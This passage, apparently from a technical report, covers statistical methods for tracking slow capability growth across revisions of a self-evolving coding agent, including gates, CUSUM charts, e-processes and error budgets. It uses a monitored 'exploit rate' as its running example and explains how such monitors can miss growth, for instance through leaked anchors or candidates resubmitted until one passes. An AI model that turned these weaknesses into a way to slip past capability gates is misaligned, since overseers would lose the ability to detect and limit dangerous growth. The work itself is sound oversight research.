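
P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The old fitting procedure penalised large values of β, so its curves were too flat. This tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which exaggerated the growth between them. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. No model had changed, and METR did not need to repeat any attempts.

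Other choices in the analysis have effects of similar size.

| Change in the measurement | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Removing the penalty | Recent models fall by up to 20% |
| Fitting another reasonable curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Treating no task as longer than eight hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% |
| Leaving out public tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, most others move by 5–10% |

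An improvement can even lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Those failures had flattened the original curve, which moved its midpoint towards longer tasks. Most of the alternatives stay within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. In a January note on the time-horizon method's limitations (METR, 2026), one of its main authors had warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

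The rules for judging an attempt can change too. In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated.

The remedy is to apply the new scorer to every stored result, including the oldest revision's. METR could correct its whole series at once because it had kept the outcome of each attempt. If the coding agent's scorer is a language model acting as a judge, the company needs the agent's actual output as well as the old verdicts. Rescoring makes the revisions comparable, but it doesn't correct a judge that scores all of them too high.

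### A changed harness

Since the harness is part of the agent, a new harness normally means a new revision. But testers often run a model in their own harness, so a change in their software can look like a change in the model. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published two scores for the same model on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the text available to it at each step. If a history recorded only the model's name, this 37-point difference could look like capability growth.

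Wang and colleagues tried several harnesses on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. The scores compare the agent's efficiency with a human baseline.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| The model vendor's own command-line harness | 44.3 | 4.6 |
| A harness built for visual games, kept fixed | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| The same harness, with memory, skills and tools that the agent can revise during the game | 77.5 | 38.2 |

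Switching from the vendor's harness to the fixed visual one barely changed Claude Opus 4.8's score but more than quadrupled GPT-5.6 Terra's. No standard correction, such as subtracting 16 points for the visual harness, would therefore make old and new results comparable, so each model needs to be tested in both harnesses.

The same problem arises when a provider withdraws a model and the developer can only re-run an old harness with a new model. Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scale and Selection*, ran an original harness and a revised one for a robot agent on 100 kitchen tasks, with two models. The revised harness raised the number of successes from 2 to 37 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain of 35, and from 37 to 83 with the stronger GPT-6 Astra, a gain of 46. These tasks were also used to develop the harness, so both gains may be too high, but the comparison still shows that growth measured with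 a replacement model can differ from growth measured with the original.

The developer should decide what the comparison is for. To measure the effect of the model or the harness alone, it can keep the other fixed. To measure how much the whole agent can now do, it should test the model and harness together as they are in use.

### Changed budgets and elicitation

An agent will usually solve more tasks with five attempts than with one. Wang and colleagues measured this on Terminal-Bench with three models. They compared an original harness with automatic harness evolution, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the harness after reading the results. The table gives the average share of tasks solved when the systems could use the tasks' own tests as feedback.

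| | Single attempt | Any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 67.6% | 82.0% |
| Harness evolution | 69.7% | 79.0% |

Comparing one attempt by the original harness with five by the evolved system would show a gain of 11.4 points. The gain is 2.1 points when each gets one attempt, and the evolved system scores three points lower than the original harness when each gets five.

Equal budgets prevent this mistake, but developers have to choose whether to measure them in steps, tokens or time. Two revisions with the same number of steps may use very different numbers of tokens, and a time limit favors whichever runs on faster servers. In Wei and colleagues' kitchen tests, the limit that mattered was one hour per attempt, so a harness that would have succeeded with more time counted as a failure.

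I would be wrong to stop at the old budget when testing a watched capability, because a cheaper model lets anyone run the agent for longer.

 

Evaluators can test both revisions at the old budget to see whether the agent has become more able, then test them again at the budget people now have to see how much harm it could do.

Elicitation, the effort to get an agent to show the most it can do, is harder to equalise because testers learn. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work on robot agents in which adding one written demonstration to the prompt raised one agent's success rate from 70% to 100% and left another's unchanged. If the company discovers such a prompt between revisions 6 and 7, the record will show a jump that revision 7 didn't cause. The company should therefore test stored revisions with the same prompts, number of trials and hours of expert effort as the current one. If revision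 0 then scores 27% instead of 20%, seven percentage points of the apparent growth were there from the beginning. The agent has grown less than it seemed to but started out more capable, so the company may want to reconsider the limit it based on the lower figure.

### Repeated runs and paired results

Scores vary even when the model and harness stay the same. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini with the original harness in two Terminal-Bench experiments. It scored 59.4% in one and 56.9% in the other. The difference is presumably due to chance, even though each score was an average of two runs.

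Chance can distort a comparison between revisions because a test may happen to contain easy tasks, and an agent may happen to succeed on a task it usually fails. Running each task several times reduces the luck in each task's result. Giving both revisions the same tasks and comparing them task by task removes much of the luck in the choice of tasks.

McNemar's test is the standard method for paired results of this kind. In the hypothetical coding agent, the true exploit rate is 20% for revision 0 and 24% for revision 4. Suppose both attempt the same 400 tasks once, with these results:

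| | Revision 4 succeeds | Revision 4 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision 0 succeeds | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Revision 0 fails | 24 | 296 | 320 |
| Total | 96 | 304 | 400 |

The two revisions had the same outcome on 368 tasks, so only the other 32 provide evidence about which is better. Revision 4 did better on 24 of these and worse on 8. If the revisions were equally able, each would be equally likely to do better on any of the 32 tasks, and the probability of revision 4 doing better on at least 24 would be about 0.35%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference.

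For larger samples, the usual approximation is

χ² = (24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 8,

which corresponds to a difference of √8, or 2.8 standard errors. Had the company given each revision a separate sample of 400 tasks, the same four-point difference would have been only 1.4 standard errors. Pairing makes the growth visible after four promotions instead of nine or ten.

The benefit of pairing depends on the agent behaving consistently. If its success on every task were pure chance, with the same probability throughout, the two revisions would disagree on about 138 tasks instead of 32, and pairing would add nothing. Running each task several times helps reduce this randomness, but the company should average the runs for each task before comparing the revisions, because three runs of 400 tasks aren't equivalent to 1,200 independent tasks. Closely related tasks aren't fully independent either, so METR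 gives each task in a large family less weight.

### Putting ability and difficulty on one scale

Anchor tasks and paired tests only use tasks that both revisions attempted. Item response models, which come from educational testing, can connect results from different tests by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each task together. A common version gives the probability that a revision solves a task as

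P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the revision's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply the task separates strong revisions from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. METR's curve has the same shape, but it takes a task's difficulty from human working time instead of estimating it from the results.

With a slope of 1, the formula rearranges to ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b. Suppose revision 0 took an old test and revision 12 took a new, harder one. Both tests have 400 tasks, including the same 100 anchors.

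| | Anchors solved | Other tasks solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision 0, old test | 20 of 100 | 90 of 300 | 110 (27.5%) |
| Revision 12, new test | 32 of 100 | 45 of 300 | 77 (19.3%) |

The total score fell by about eight points. To find out whether ability fell, treat the tasks within each group as equally hard and set the anchors' difficulty to zero. The abilities are then

θ₀ = ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.39 and θ₁₂ = ln(0.32 / 0.68) = −0.75,

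so ability rose by 0.63. Revision 12 solved 15% of the new tasks, which gives them a difficulty of −0.75 − ln(0.15 / 0.85) = 0.98. The same calculation for revision 0 gives the old tasks a difficulty of −0.54. With all the values on one scale, the model can fill in the missing results. Revision 0 would solve about 9% of the new tasks, and revision 12 about 45% of the old ones.

In the completed scores, the agent gained 14 points on the old test and eight on the new one. Both gains reflect the same rise in ability, but they differ because scores change most when a test's tasks are close to the agent's level. A flag triggered by a fixed gain in percentage points is therefore less sensitive when the tasks become much too hard or too easy.

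In this example, all the information about growth comes from the 100 anchors. The other tasks add none, because only one revision attempted each group and the model has to use the result to estimate the group's difficulty. The estimate of 0.63 has a standard error of about 0.33, so the evidence is weak. Testing a few stored revisions on both versions would strengthen the link.

Answers to the anchors can also leak. If revision 12 solved 32 anchors, but ten of them only because its notes contained the answers, its total should be 22, and its ability rose by 0.12 instead of 0.63. The company should check whether a revision improves much more on anchors than on comparable tasks it has never seen.

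Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the same curve to link whole benchmarks, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because the method requires the same models to appear on different benchmarks. On this scale, the best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

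They think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, since few models have done well on them. The equivalent in a promotion history is a set of new exploit tasks that every revision fails. These failures show that the tasks are hard, but not how hard, and we can't detect growth from them until some revision starts to succeed. The opposite problem arises when tasks become too easy. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even its enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

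A single ability score is more limiting when the company is tracking one particular capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on a coding benchmark than their statistical model predicted, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on a benchmark that involves images. If an agent's exploit skills grew while its other skills stayed the same, a general scale would show little growth. The company should therefore build the scale from exploit tasks alone and look for groups of tasks on which a revision does much better than its overall ability predicts.

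Ho and colleagues also used benchmark averages, because results for individual questions were often unavailable. Some of their data came from tests with different harnesses, and any resulting difference in scores appears in their model as a difference in ability. Linking tests through shared tasks corrects for task difficulty, but the harness and budget still have to match.

### Why winning scores overstate growth

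All of these methods assume that a score is as likely to be too high as too low. Scores in a promotion history are usually more likely to be too high, because the gate selected the high ones.

Suppose ten candidates for the coding agent each have a true repair rate of 60%, the same as their predecessor's. On a test of 200 bugs, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will average about 65%. Promoting that candidate raises the recorded score by about five points, even though the agent hasn't improved. If later candidates have to beat the last winning score, the recorded score will keep rising, and after 120 equally good candidates the highest score will average about 69%.

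Wei and colleagues measured how much of such a rise carries over to new tasks. A coding agent controlled a simulated robot arm through a 3D view in a browser. In each of 30 rounds, another agent proposed one change to its harness. Under their champion-challenger rule, the changed harness replaced the current one only if it succeeded on more of the same fixed cases. They repeated the experiment with different numbers of cases, then tested each final harness on 100 attempts at other tasks. The original harness succeeded in 51% of attempts at those tasks.

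| Fixed cases | Success on fixed cases, start to finish | Promotions | Success on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% to 40% | 1 | 47% |
| 10 | 30% to 70% | 3 | 54% |
| 20 | 40% to 55% | 2 | 51% |
| 100 | 41% to 60% | 8 | 67% |

With five cases, success doubled from one case to two. With ten cases, the agent gained 40 points on the fixed cases but three on the other tasks, which is within the range of chance. Only the experiment with 100 cases produced a clear improvement, with a gain of 16 points on other tasks, close to the recorded 19. Wei and colleagues ran one experiment of each size, so the exact figures could easily have been different. But selection bias would produce this pattern, since luck has less influence on a larger test.

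Results were worse when the researchers removed the gate and accepted every change, with success on 20 fixed cases falling from 40% to 15% within 20 rounds. Selection can therefore still help the agent, even though it makes the scores misleading.

Wang and colleagues found a similar gap on Terminal-Bench. They evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, used ten more to choose the best harness, and tested it on 34 that the process had never used. The average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

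Reusing the gate's tasks makes the bias worse in two ways. Every new candidate gets another chance to be lucky on the same tasks, and whoever writes the changes gradually learns what those tasks require. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the agent proposing changes read a full record of every attempt. An agent without that record can still learn from past acceptances and rejections which kinds of change pass the gate.

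*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* requires new validation data after each promotion. The old data were used to choose the new revision, so they are no longer an independent test of it. They also record which tasks the previous revision failed, and the new one may fail different tasks.

Fresh tasks solve the problem because a candidate's luck on the old tasks doesn't affect its luck on new ones. Its score on the new tasks is as likely to be too low as too high, however it was chosen. Rerunning the old tasks solves only part of the problem, because it removes the luck of individual attempts but not the advantage of a harness that suits those tasks. Once someone uses the fresh tasks to choose between candidates, the chosen candidate's score on them also tends to be too high.

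After each promotion, the company can draw a new batch of tasks and run both the latest revision and a stored reference revision on it, so the reference stays the same even though the tasks change. The comparison is then paired, and neither revision has had a chance to adapt to the tasks. If the company also needs permanent anchor tasks, an auditor can keep them secret and out of the promotion gate.

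For a watched capability, selection can hide growth instead of exaggerating it. Suppose several candidates have a true exploit rate of 30%, and the gate accepts only those that score 30% or less on 400 tasks. About half will pass, and their recorded scores will average about 28%, because the gate excludes the candidates that scored above their true rate by chance. If a developer keeps submitting slightly altered candidates until one passes, the recorded scores will be too low. The company should test the promoted revision again on fresh exploit tasks and use that score to calculate total growth.

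Repeated tests in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* show how a strict gate can also miss growth. The experiment used a fixed language model and DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems. Three methods each proposed 96 changes to the harness. The gate judged them on 48 tasks, and the researchers later ran the valid candidates and the existing agent three more times on 56 tasks that neither the gate nor the search had used. To meet the target, a change had to add at least five points to the overall score through tasks the agent had previously failed, with limited effect on those it had solved.

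By these later estimates, 37, 25 and 33 changes from the three methods met the target, a total of 95 out of 288. The gate had passed only two changes, both among the 95. The total is uncertain because three runs per task leave room for luck, and some changes may have gained by making extra calls to the model. But one rejected change did improve results on those 56 tasks, with 95% confidence. The agent succeeded in 89 of 168 runs with the change and 56 of 168 without it. The estimated gain at the gate was also large enough, but 48 tasks were too few to rule out a smaller one.

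The same test shows why the baseline also needs fresh runs. The existing agent had originally failed 39 of the 56 tasks, but it succeeded in 12 of 117 new attempts at those 39. The changed agent succeeded in 41 of 117. With the original failures as the baseline, the researchers would have measured a gain of 35 percentage points on these tasks, instead of the 25 they measured with fresh runs. The extra ten points would have come from choosing tasks that the existing agent had already failed once.

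## Which statistical tests find slow growth in a sequence of revisions?

After 12 promotions, the hypothetical coding agent has 13 scores, each from 400 exploit tasks. Comparing the last revision with the first uses only two of these scores, and comparing each revision with the one before it hides the growth, but other tests use the whole series. A fitted trend suits a finished record, while a cumulative sum chart suits one to which scores are still being added. Change-point detection estimates when growth began or sped up. Confidence sequences and e-processes let the company check after every revision while still controlling its error rate.

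As before, the true exploit rate rises by one percentage point at each promotion, from 20% to 32%, and every revision gets fresh tasks unless stated otherwise.

### A fitted trend

The company can fit a straight line to the scores and ask whether it is steeper than chance would produce. If xᵢ is the score of revision i in percentage points, the least-squares slope is

b = Σ(i − 6)xᵢ / Σ(i − 6)²,

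where 6 is the middle revision number and the denominator is 182. The expected slope is one point per revision. Its standard error is about 0.16, so the slope is about 6.2 standard errors above zero, compared with 3.9 for the difference between the two ends. A flag set at three standard errors would go off with a probability above 99.9%, instead of 82%. After only eight promotions the probabilities are 74% for the slope and 37% for the two ends.

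This advantage comes from using more data, 5,200 task results instead of 800. If the company can still run revision 0, it would do better to run 2,600 tasks on each of the first and latest revisions, which would make the difference about 10 standard errors. A trend test is therefore most useful when the gate has already collected the results or the old revisions no longer run.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and come only from sampling. If changes in the provider's servers added another two points of random variation to each test, the slope would be only about 4.6 standard errors above zero, and a company using the original formula would overstate its evidence.

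*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses a trend test that takes the scatter from the data instead. The test fits a flat line to the scores, then repeatedly flips the signs of their deviations from it at random and recalculates the slope. If few of these artificial slopes are as steep as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the trend.

### The cumulative sum chart

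The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. It adds up small excesses over a baseline until the total is too large to ignore. For the coding agent, let z be the rise over a known 20% baseline in units of two points, the standard error of one score. After each revision the company calculates

S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds 5. Subtracting 0.5 makes the sum drift downwards when the rate hasn't changed. The zero floor stops a long quiet period from building up credit against later growth.

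| Revision | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 21% | 22% | 23% | 24% | 25% | 26% |
| z without random error | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| S | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Without random error, S equals the alarm level at revision 5 and exceeds it at revision 6. By then the agent has gained six points, four short of the company's limit of 10. With random error, the probability of an alarm is at least 83% by revision 6 and at least 97% by revision 7. If the true rate stays at 20%, a false alarm comes after 931 revisions on average.

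The amount subtracted determines which changes the chart detects best. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends subtracting half the rise to be detected, so 0.5 suits a lasting rise of one standard error. The exact choice matters little here. A chart that subtracts 0.25 and raises an alarm above 8 gives a false alarm every 737 revisions on average, and it also raises its alarm at revision 6.

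Misjudging the scatter matters more. If the scores really have a standard error of 2.8 points instead of 2, the average time to a false alarm falls from 931 revisions to roughly 94. The usual tables also show how quickly a chart detects a sudden, lasting jump rather than steady growth. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) provides software that calculates the delay when the average drifts.

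### When did the growth start?

Change-point detection compares two explanations for the results so far: nothing has changed, or something changed at an unknown time. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write the classical procedure as

Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1),

where Lₙ is how many times more probable the newest result is after the change than before it. The procedure multiplies the evidence together and starts again from 1 whenever the earlier evidence has fallen below 1. For normally distributed scores and a two-point rise, the logarithm of Lₙ is z − 0.5. The CUSUM chart is therefore the same procedure on a logarithmic scale, and its alarm level of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1.

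For a single change between two known distributions, no procedure with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case average detection delay than the CUSUM chart. Slow growth is a series of changes of unknown size, so this result doesn't prove that the chart is the best choice for detecting it, though it is still a good one.

Shin and colleagues relax the requirement for known distributions. Their e-detector is a non-negative quantity M that satisfies E[M at τ] ≤ E[τ] for any stopping time τ, as long as nothing has changed. If the alarm goes off when M reaches 1,000, the average of M at that time is at least 1,000, so the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 observations. An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the company can combine versions tuned to rises of two, five and ten points.

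They applied the method to eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. The method had to detect a rise in the team's average points margin from −1 or lower to above 1. It assumed that no margin exceeded 80 points, and it allowed a false alarm no more than once in 1,000 games on average. The alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned. Classical methods would have required a model of the scores or a long history of stable performance, and both are rarely available for an agent under constant revision.

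To ask when the *rate* of growth altered, the company can fit a line with a bend:

xᵢ = a + b·i + c·max(0, i − τ) + error.

A test for a bend in the trend tries each possible revision τ as the location of the bend and keeps the one that fits best. The change in slope at τ is c. Because trying many revisions makes it more likely that one will appear to fit a bend by chance, the evidence that c is nonzero must be stronger than if τ had been chosen in advance.

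In the original example, this test should find nothing because the agent grows at the same rate throughout. If instead the score stays at 20% for six promotions and then rises by two points at each of the next six, the overall slope is still about 6.3 standard errors above zero. The change in slope is only about 3.2 standard errors above zero, even when the test is given the correct revision for the bend. A bend anywhere between revisions 4 and 8 would fit almost as well, so the scores give little evidence of when the growth began, even though they show convincingly that it happened.

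### Checking after every revision

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable for one check at a sample size chosen in advance. If the company keeps adding results and recalculating the interval, it will almost certainly exclude the truth at some point. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, develop intervals for continuous checking, an idea they trace back to Darling and Robbins in 1967. A confidence sequence satisfies

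P(for every t, the true value at t lies in interval t) ≥ 95%.

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) notes that these intervals differ from ordinary ones because "for every t" is inside the probability statement. The probability is that the whole series of intervals is right at once, so the company can stop at any time for any reason.

A simple formula from Howard and colleagues, adapted to tasks that an agent either solves or fails, gives the interval

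average score ± 0.85 √[(ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t],

where t is the number of tasks so far and α is the allowed error, 0.05 here. After 400 tasks the margin is about 10 points, compared with about four for an ordinary interval. Howard and colleagues recommend this formula only when simplicity is essential, because their tighter versions keep the intervals less than twice as wide as ordinary ones. For large samples, *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) offers approximate versions that adapt to the actual variance and can be used for proportions.

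The true rate can change over time, and the intervals then cover the average of the true rates so far. For the coding agent, that average is 24% over revisions 1 to 7, and the margin after 2,800 tasks is 3.9 points. If the observed rates matched the true rates exactly, the interval would therefore first exclude 20% at revision 7.

An e-process is the betting counterpart of a confidence sequence, and the stake in ZayxShawn's *PACE* is an example. Suppose the company starts with a stake of 1, then multiplies it by 1.25 each time the agent solves an exploit task and by 0.9375 each time it fails. If the agent's true success rate is 20%, the bet is fair, since 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.9375 = 1. The company raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20. Without growth, the chance of an alarm is at most one in 20, as in *PACE*, by an inequality Jean Ville proved in 1939.

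With the slow growth, a typical stake falls to about 0.12 after revision 2, recovers to 1.4 by revision 4, and reaches 26 at revision 5. With random error, the probability of an alarm is at least about 77% by revision 6 and 93% by revision 7.

The weakness of this bet is that it carries forward losses from before the growth starts. Ten unchanged revisions beforehand would typically shrink the stake enough to delay the alarm from the fifth growing revision to the tenth. E-detectors avoid this by starting a new bet at every observation, but they limit the average frequency of false alarms rather than the chance of ever having one.

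The table shows when each method would raise an alarm if every score equalled the true rate.

| Test | Setting | Alarm at revision |
|---|---|---|
| Last revision against the first | Three standard errors | 10 |
| Fitted slope | Three standard errors | 7 |
| Confidence sequence for the average rate | 5% chance of ever being wrong | 7 |
| CUSUM | Alarm above 5 | 6 |
| Betting stake | At most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm | 5 |

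These settings allow different false alarm rates, so the table doesn't rank the methods. Only the last three need a known baseline.

### Baselines, reused tasks and branches

In practice the company has only an estimate of the baseline, and any error in it affects every later comparison. If revision 0 scored 22% on its 400 tasks by luck and the company used that as the baseline, the chart would pass its alarm level at revision 8 instead of revision 6. If revision 0 scored 18%, the chart would give a false alarm after about 10 revisions on average, even if the agent never changed.

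A larger initial test helps only somewhat. With 10,000 tasks, the baseline's standard error is 0.4 points. If the baseline estimate is too low by that amount, a false alarm still occurs after only about 200 revisions on average.

A better remedy is to run the stored revision 0 again beside each new revision, on fresh tasks. Errors in its measured score then vary from test to test instead of biasing every result in the same direction. Even with separate samples for the two revisions, the chart would pass its alarm level at revision 7, only one revision later than with a perfectly known baseline. If revision 0 no longer runs, the company can use a method that tests for a change from any level to any other. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes one by Shekhar and Ramdas that builds on confidence sequences.

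If the company tests every revision on the same 400 tasks, an easy set raises all the scores together. This leaves the slope unchanged and makes its estimate more precise than the usual formula suggests. But an easy set looks like growth on the chart unless the company also measured the baseline on those tasks. Reuse also lets the agent adapt to the tasks, and none of these tests can distinguish that adaptation from real growth.

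Reusing tasks can break the guarantee of an e-process, because earlier results help predict later ones. Wu and colleagues show that a test remains valid if the company finalizes the candidate and then draws tasks at random, with replacement, from a stored pool. The conclusion then applies only to that pool.

Uneven growth affects the methods differently. If the exploit rate rose to 26% by revision 6 and fell back to 20% by revision 12, the fitted slope would be zero and a comparison of the two ends would find no difference, but the chart would have raised an alarm at revision 6. If the rate instead stayed at 20% for eight promotions and then rose by three points at each of the last four, no single gain would reach the five-point flag. The chart would raise its alarm at revision 11, after the agent had gained nine points, and the slope would be about 5.2 standard errors above zero by the end.

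Each branch of the revision history should be tested separately. Suppose the company develops two versions from revision 6, one that keeps growing and one that stays at 26%. Placing both in one series by date would flatten the trend and could make real growth look like noise. The company should follow each line of descent from revision 0 and give each branch its own copy of the chart's value at revision 6. The branches share the earlier results, so their alarms aren't independent. When a revision combines two parents, carrying forward the larger of the parents' chart values is cautious but will cause more false alarms. A direct comparison with revision 0 avoids these complications because it doesn't depend on the revisions in between.

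### Many tests and one error budget

Twelve independent tests with a 5% error rate have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. If the company tests 20 capabilities this way, it runs 240 tests and should expect 12 false alarms even if no capability grows.

For a fixed number of tests, the company can divide its total error allowance δ equally between them. For an unlimited sequence the shares have to shrink, and Wu and colleagues give the k-th test

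αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), each term cancels part of the next, and the shares add up to exactly δ. Sengupta uses δ / [3.39 k ln²(k + 1)], which leaves more for very late tests. Sengupta warns against replacing 3.39 with 2, which would make the shares add up to 1.69δ.

| Test | Wu and colleagues | Sengupta | Equal split over 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 3.1% | 0.05% |
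| 10th | 0.045% | 0.026% | 0.05% |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 0.0007% | 0.05% |

The figures are for a total of 5%. A test uses up its share of that total even if it fails or someone interrupts it, because otherwise the company could repeat the test until it got the result it wanted.

Watching more capabilities adds little delay in the example. With 20 independent CUSUM charts, the average time to a false alarm falls from 931 revisions to about 47. Raising the alarm level from 5 to about 8 restores the original average and delays the alarm by only one revision. E-processes for different capabilities can be averaged, even when the results are related. If only the exploit stake grows and the other 19 fall to nearly nothing, the exploit stake has to reach 400 to bring the average to 20. A typical exploit stake passes 400 at revision 6, which is also a delay of one revision.

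The company should also decide which error matters. A false alarm about growth may take a few days to review, so limiting the expected share of alarms that are false could be enough. Promoting an agent that exceeds a safety limit may be much harder to correct, and if so, it is worth running the extra tests needed to limit the chance of ever doing it.

### What certified improvement costs

A revised version of *Statistical Gödel Machines*, which Wu and colleagues first published in October 2025, adds controlled experiments that measure the downside of their error budget. In one experiment, a program calculated 36 integrals, and each proposed change altered how finely it divided an interval. The score was the share of answers within a set tolerance.

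Each method was tested in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. With the error budget, runs finished with an average score of 77.7% and used 2,848 paired comparisons. A quick screen alone finished at 75.8% with 320 comparisons, about a ninth as many. A simpler method, which confirmed each change at the 5% level with no shared budget, also reached 77.7%, with 2,634 comparisons. Neither confirming method promoted a change that failed to improve the score. At a stricter tolerance, all three methods finished with the same score, and even the screen made no errors.

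The shared budget reduced useful promotions more when improvements were small. In a simulation where the largest available gains were 0.10, it promoted an average of 0.32 useful changes per run, compared with 1.30 for separate 5% tests. This is partly because its tests grow stricter. A gain of that size has a 29% chance of passing confirmation at the 5% level, but less than a 5% chance by the shared budget's tenth test. Even with the best possible test on the same 512 observations, the gain would pass only 15% of the time at that point.

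The budget reduced the share of runs with any false promotion from as much as 4% to at most 0.2%. But almost all the false promotions it prevented were of changes with no effect, and harmful promotions were very rare under both methods.

Wu and colleagues also tried the gate on a real image classifier. The first candidate gained 11.9 points in 25,000 paired comparisons, and the gate promoted it. The second had gained 0.43 points on development data but lost 0.02 points in the confirming test, so the gate kept the existing model. Training took about four hours, and each confirming test about half a minute. In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues describe the learning runs from the original version as exploratory and say that the evidence shown for some of the reported improvements does not certify them.

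Confirmation costs far more for an agent that has to work through long tasks. Sengupta's system, published in July 2026, tests proposed changes to a coding agent's harness by running the old and new versions on the same tasks. Its gate calculates

L = lower confidence limit of the gain − ε × (distance between the two score distributions),

and promotes the change if L is above a small negative tolerance. The confidence limit comes from a confidence sequence, and the second term allows for the change altering the kind of data the agent will meet. Sengupta treats ε as a setting, because the system has no reliable way to estimate it while running. Whether the error guarantee survives when an agent's own changes affect its later tests is an open question.

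The experiments used 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Sengupta left this gate out of the main runs because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for the rest of the system combined. In a separate run, the gate accepted no changes. The agent solved 36 tasks in that run, compared with 29 in an earlier control run with all the algorithms turned off. The harness was effectively the same in both, and Sengupta attributes the difference to chance. Without the log of rejected changes, those seven extra tasks could have been recorded as growth.

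So few promotions are unsurprising given the number of tasks. For 52 paired differences, the simple formula from Howard and colleagues gives a margin of about 55 points. Sharper methods would narrow the margin, but hardly enough to confirm a gain of a few points.

### From certifying improvement to limiting growth

Both systems certify that a candidate is better than its predecessor, but a gate for a watched capability must certify that growth since a fixed reference revision is below a limit u.

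For an e-process like the one Wu and colleagues use, let X be the candidate's result on a task minus the reference's, so that X is 1, 0 or −1. Their gate multiplies its stake by 1 + λX, where λ sets the size of the bet, and promotes the candidate when the stake is large enough. The reversed gate uses

1 + λ(u − X), with λ below 1/(1 − u) so that the stake stays positive.

If the true growth is u or more, this is a fair or losing bet, and the stake is unlikely to become large. The error budget now limits the chance of ever promoting a revision above the ceiling. In Sengupta's gate, the upper confidence limit replaces the lower one, and the result must be at most u. The correction for changing data also has to switch sign and be added to the upper limit, because subtracting it would make the ceiling easier to pass.

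The gate needs many tasks because a pass requires positive evidence, not just the absence of an alarm. Suppose an agent's exploit rate hasn't changed, and the company wants it to pass the gate 95% of the time with a five-point ceiling. A conservative formula from Wu and colleagues gives about 10,700 paired tasks for the first test, 16,200 for the tenth and 21,800 for the hundredth. The number of tasks only about doubles by the hundredth test, even though the error share shrinks about 5,000-fold.

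If the company instead keeps the number of tasks fixed, approvals become steadily rarer. Wu and colleagues prove that a gate with a finite error budget eventually stops approving changes when each test can supply only a limited amount of evidence. This is a safe way to fail for a watched capability, but it also blocks updates unrelated to exploits. The company can add tasks or start a new budget after a full review, though the original lifetime guarantee no longer holds under a new budget.

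### False alarms against delay

A lower CUSUM alarm level detects growth sooner but produces more false alarms. The table assumes normally distributed errors and a known baseline. Its last two columns give the average delay between a sudden, lasting rise and the alarm.

| Alarm level | Average revisions to a false alarm | Alarm in the slow-growth example | Delay after a 2-point jump | Delay after a 1-point jump |
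|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | Revision 4 | 4.5 revisions | 10 revisions |
| 3 | 118 | Revision 5 | 6.4 | 17 |
| 4 | 335 | Revision 5 | 8.4 | 27 |
| 5 | 931 | Revision 6 | 10.4 | 38 |
| 6 | 2,553 | Revision 6 | 12.4 | 51 |

Lowering the level from 5 to 2 would catch the slow growth two revisions earlier, at four points instead of six, but false alarms would be 24 times as frequent. With one promotion a week, the company would get a false alarm every nine months instead of about every 18 years. If it watched 20 capabilities at the lower level, it would get one about every two weeks.

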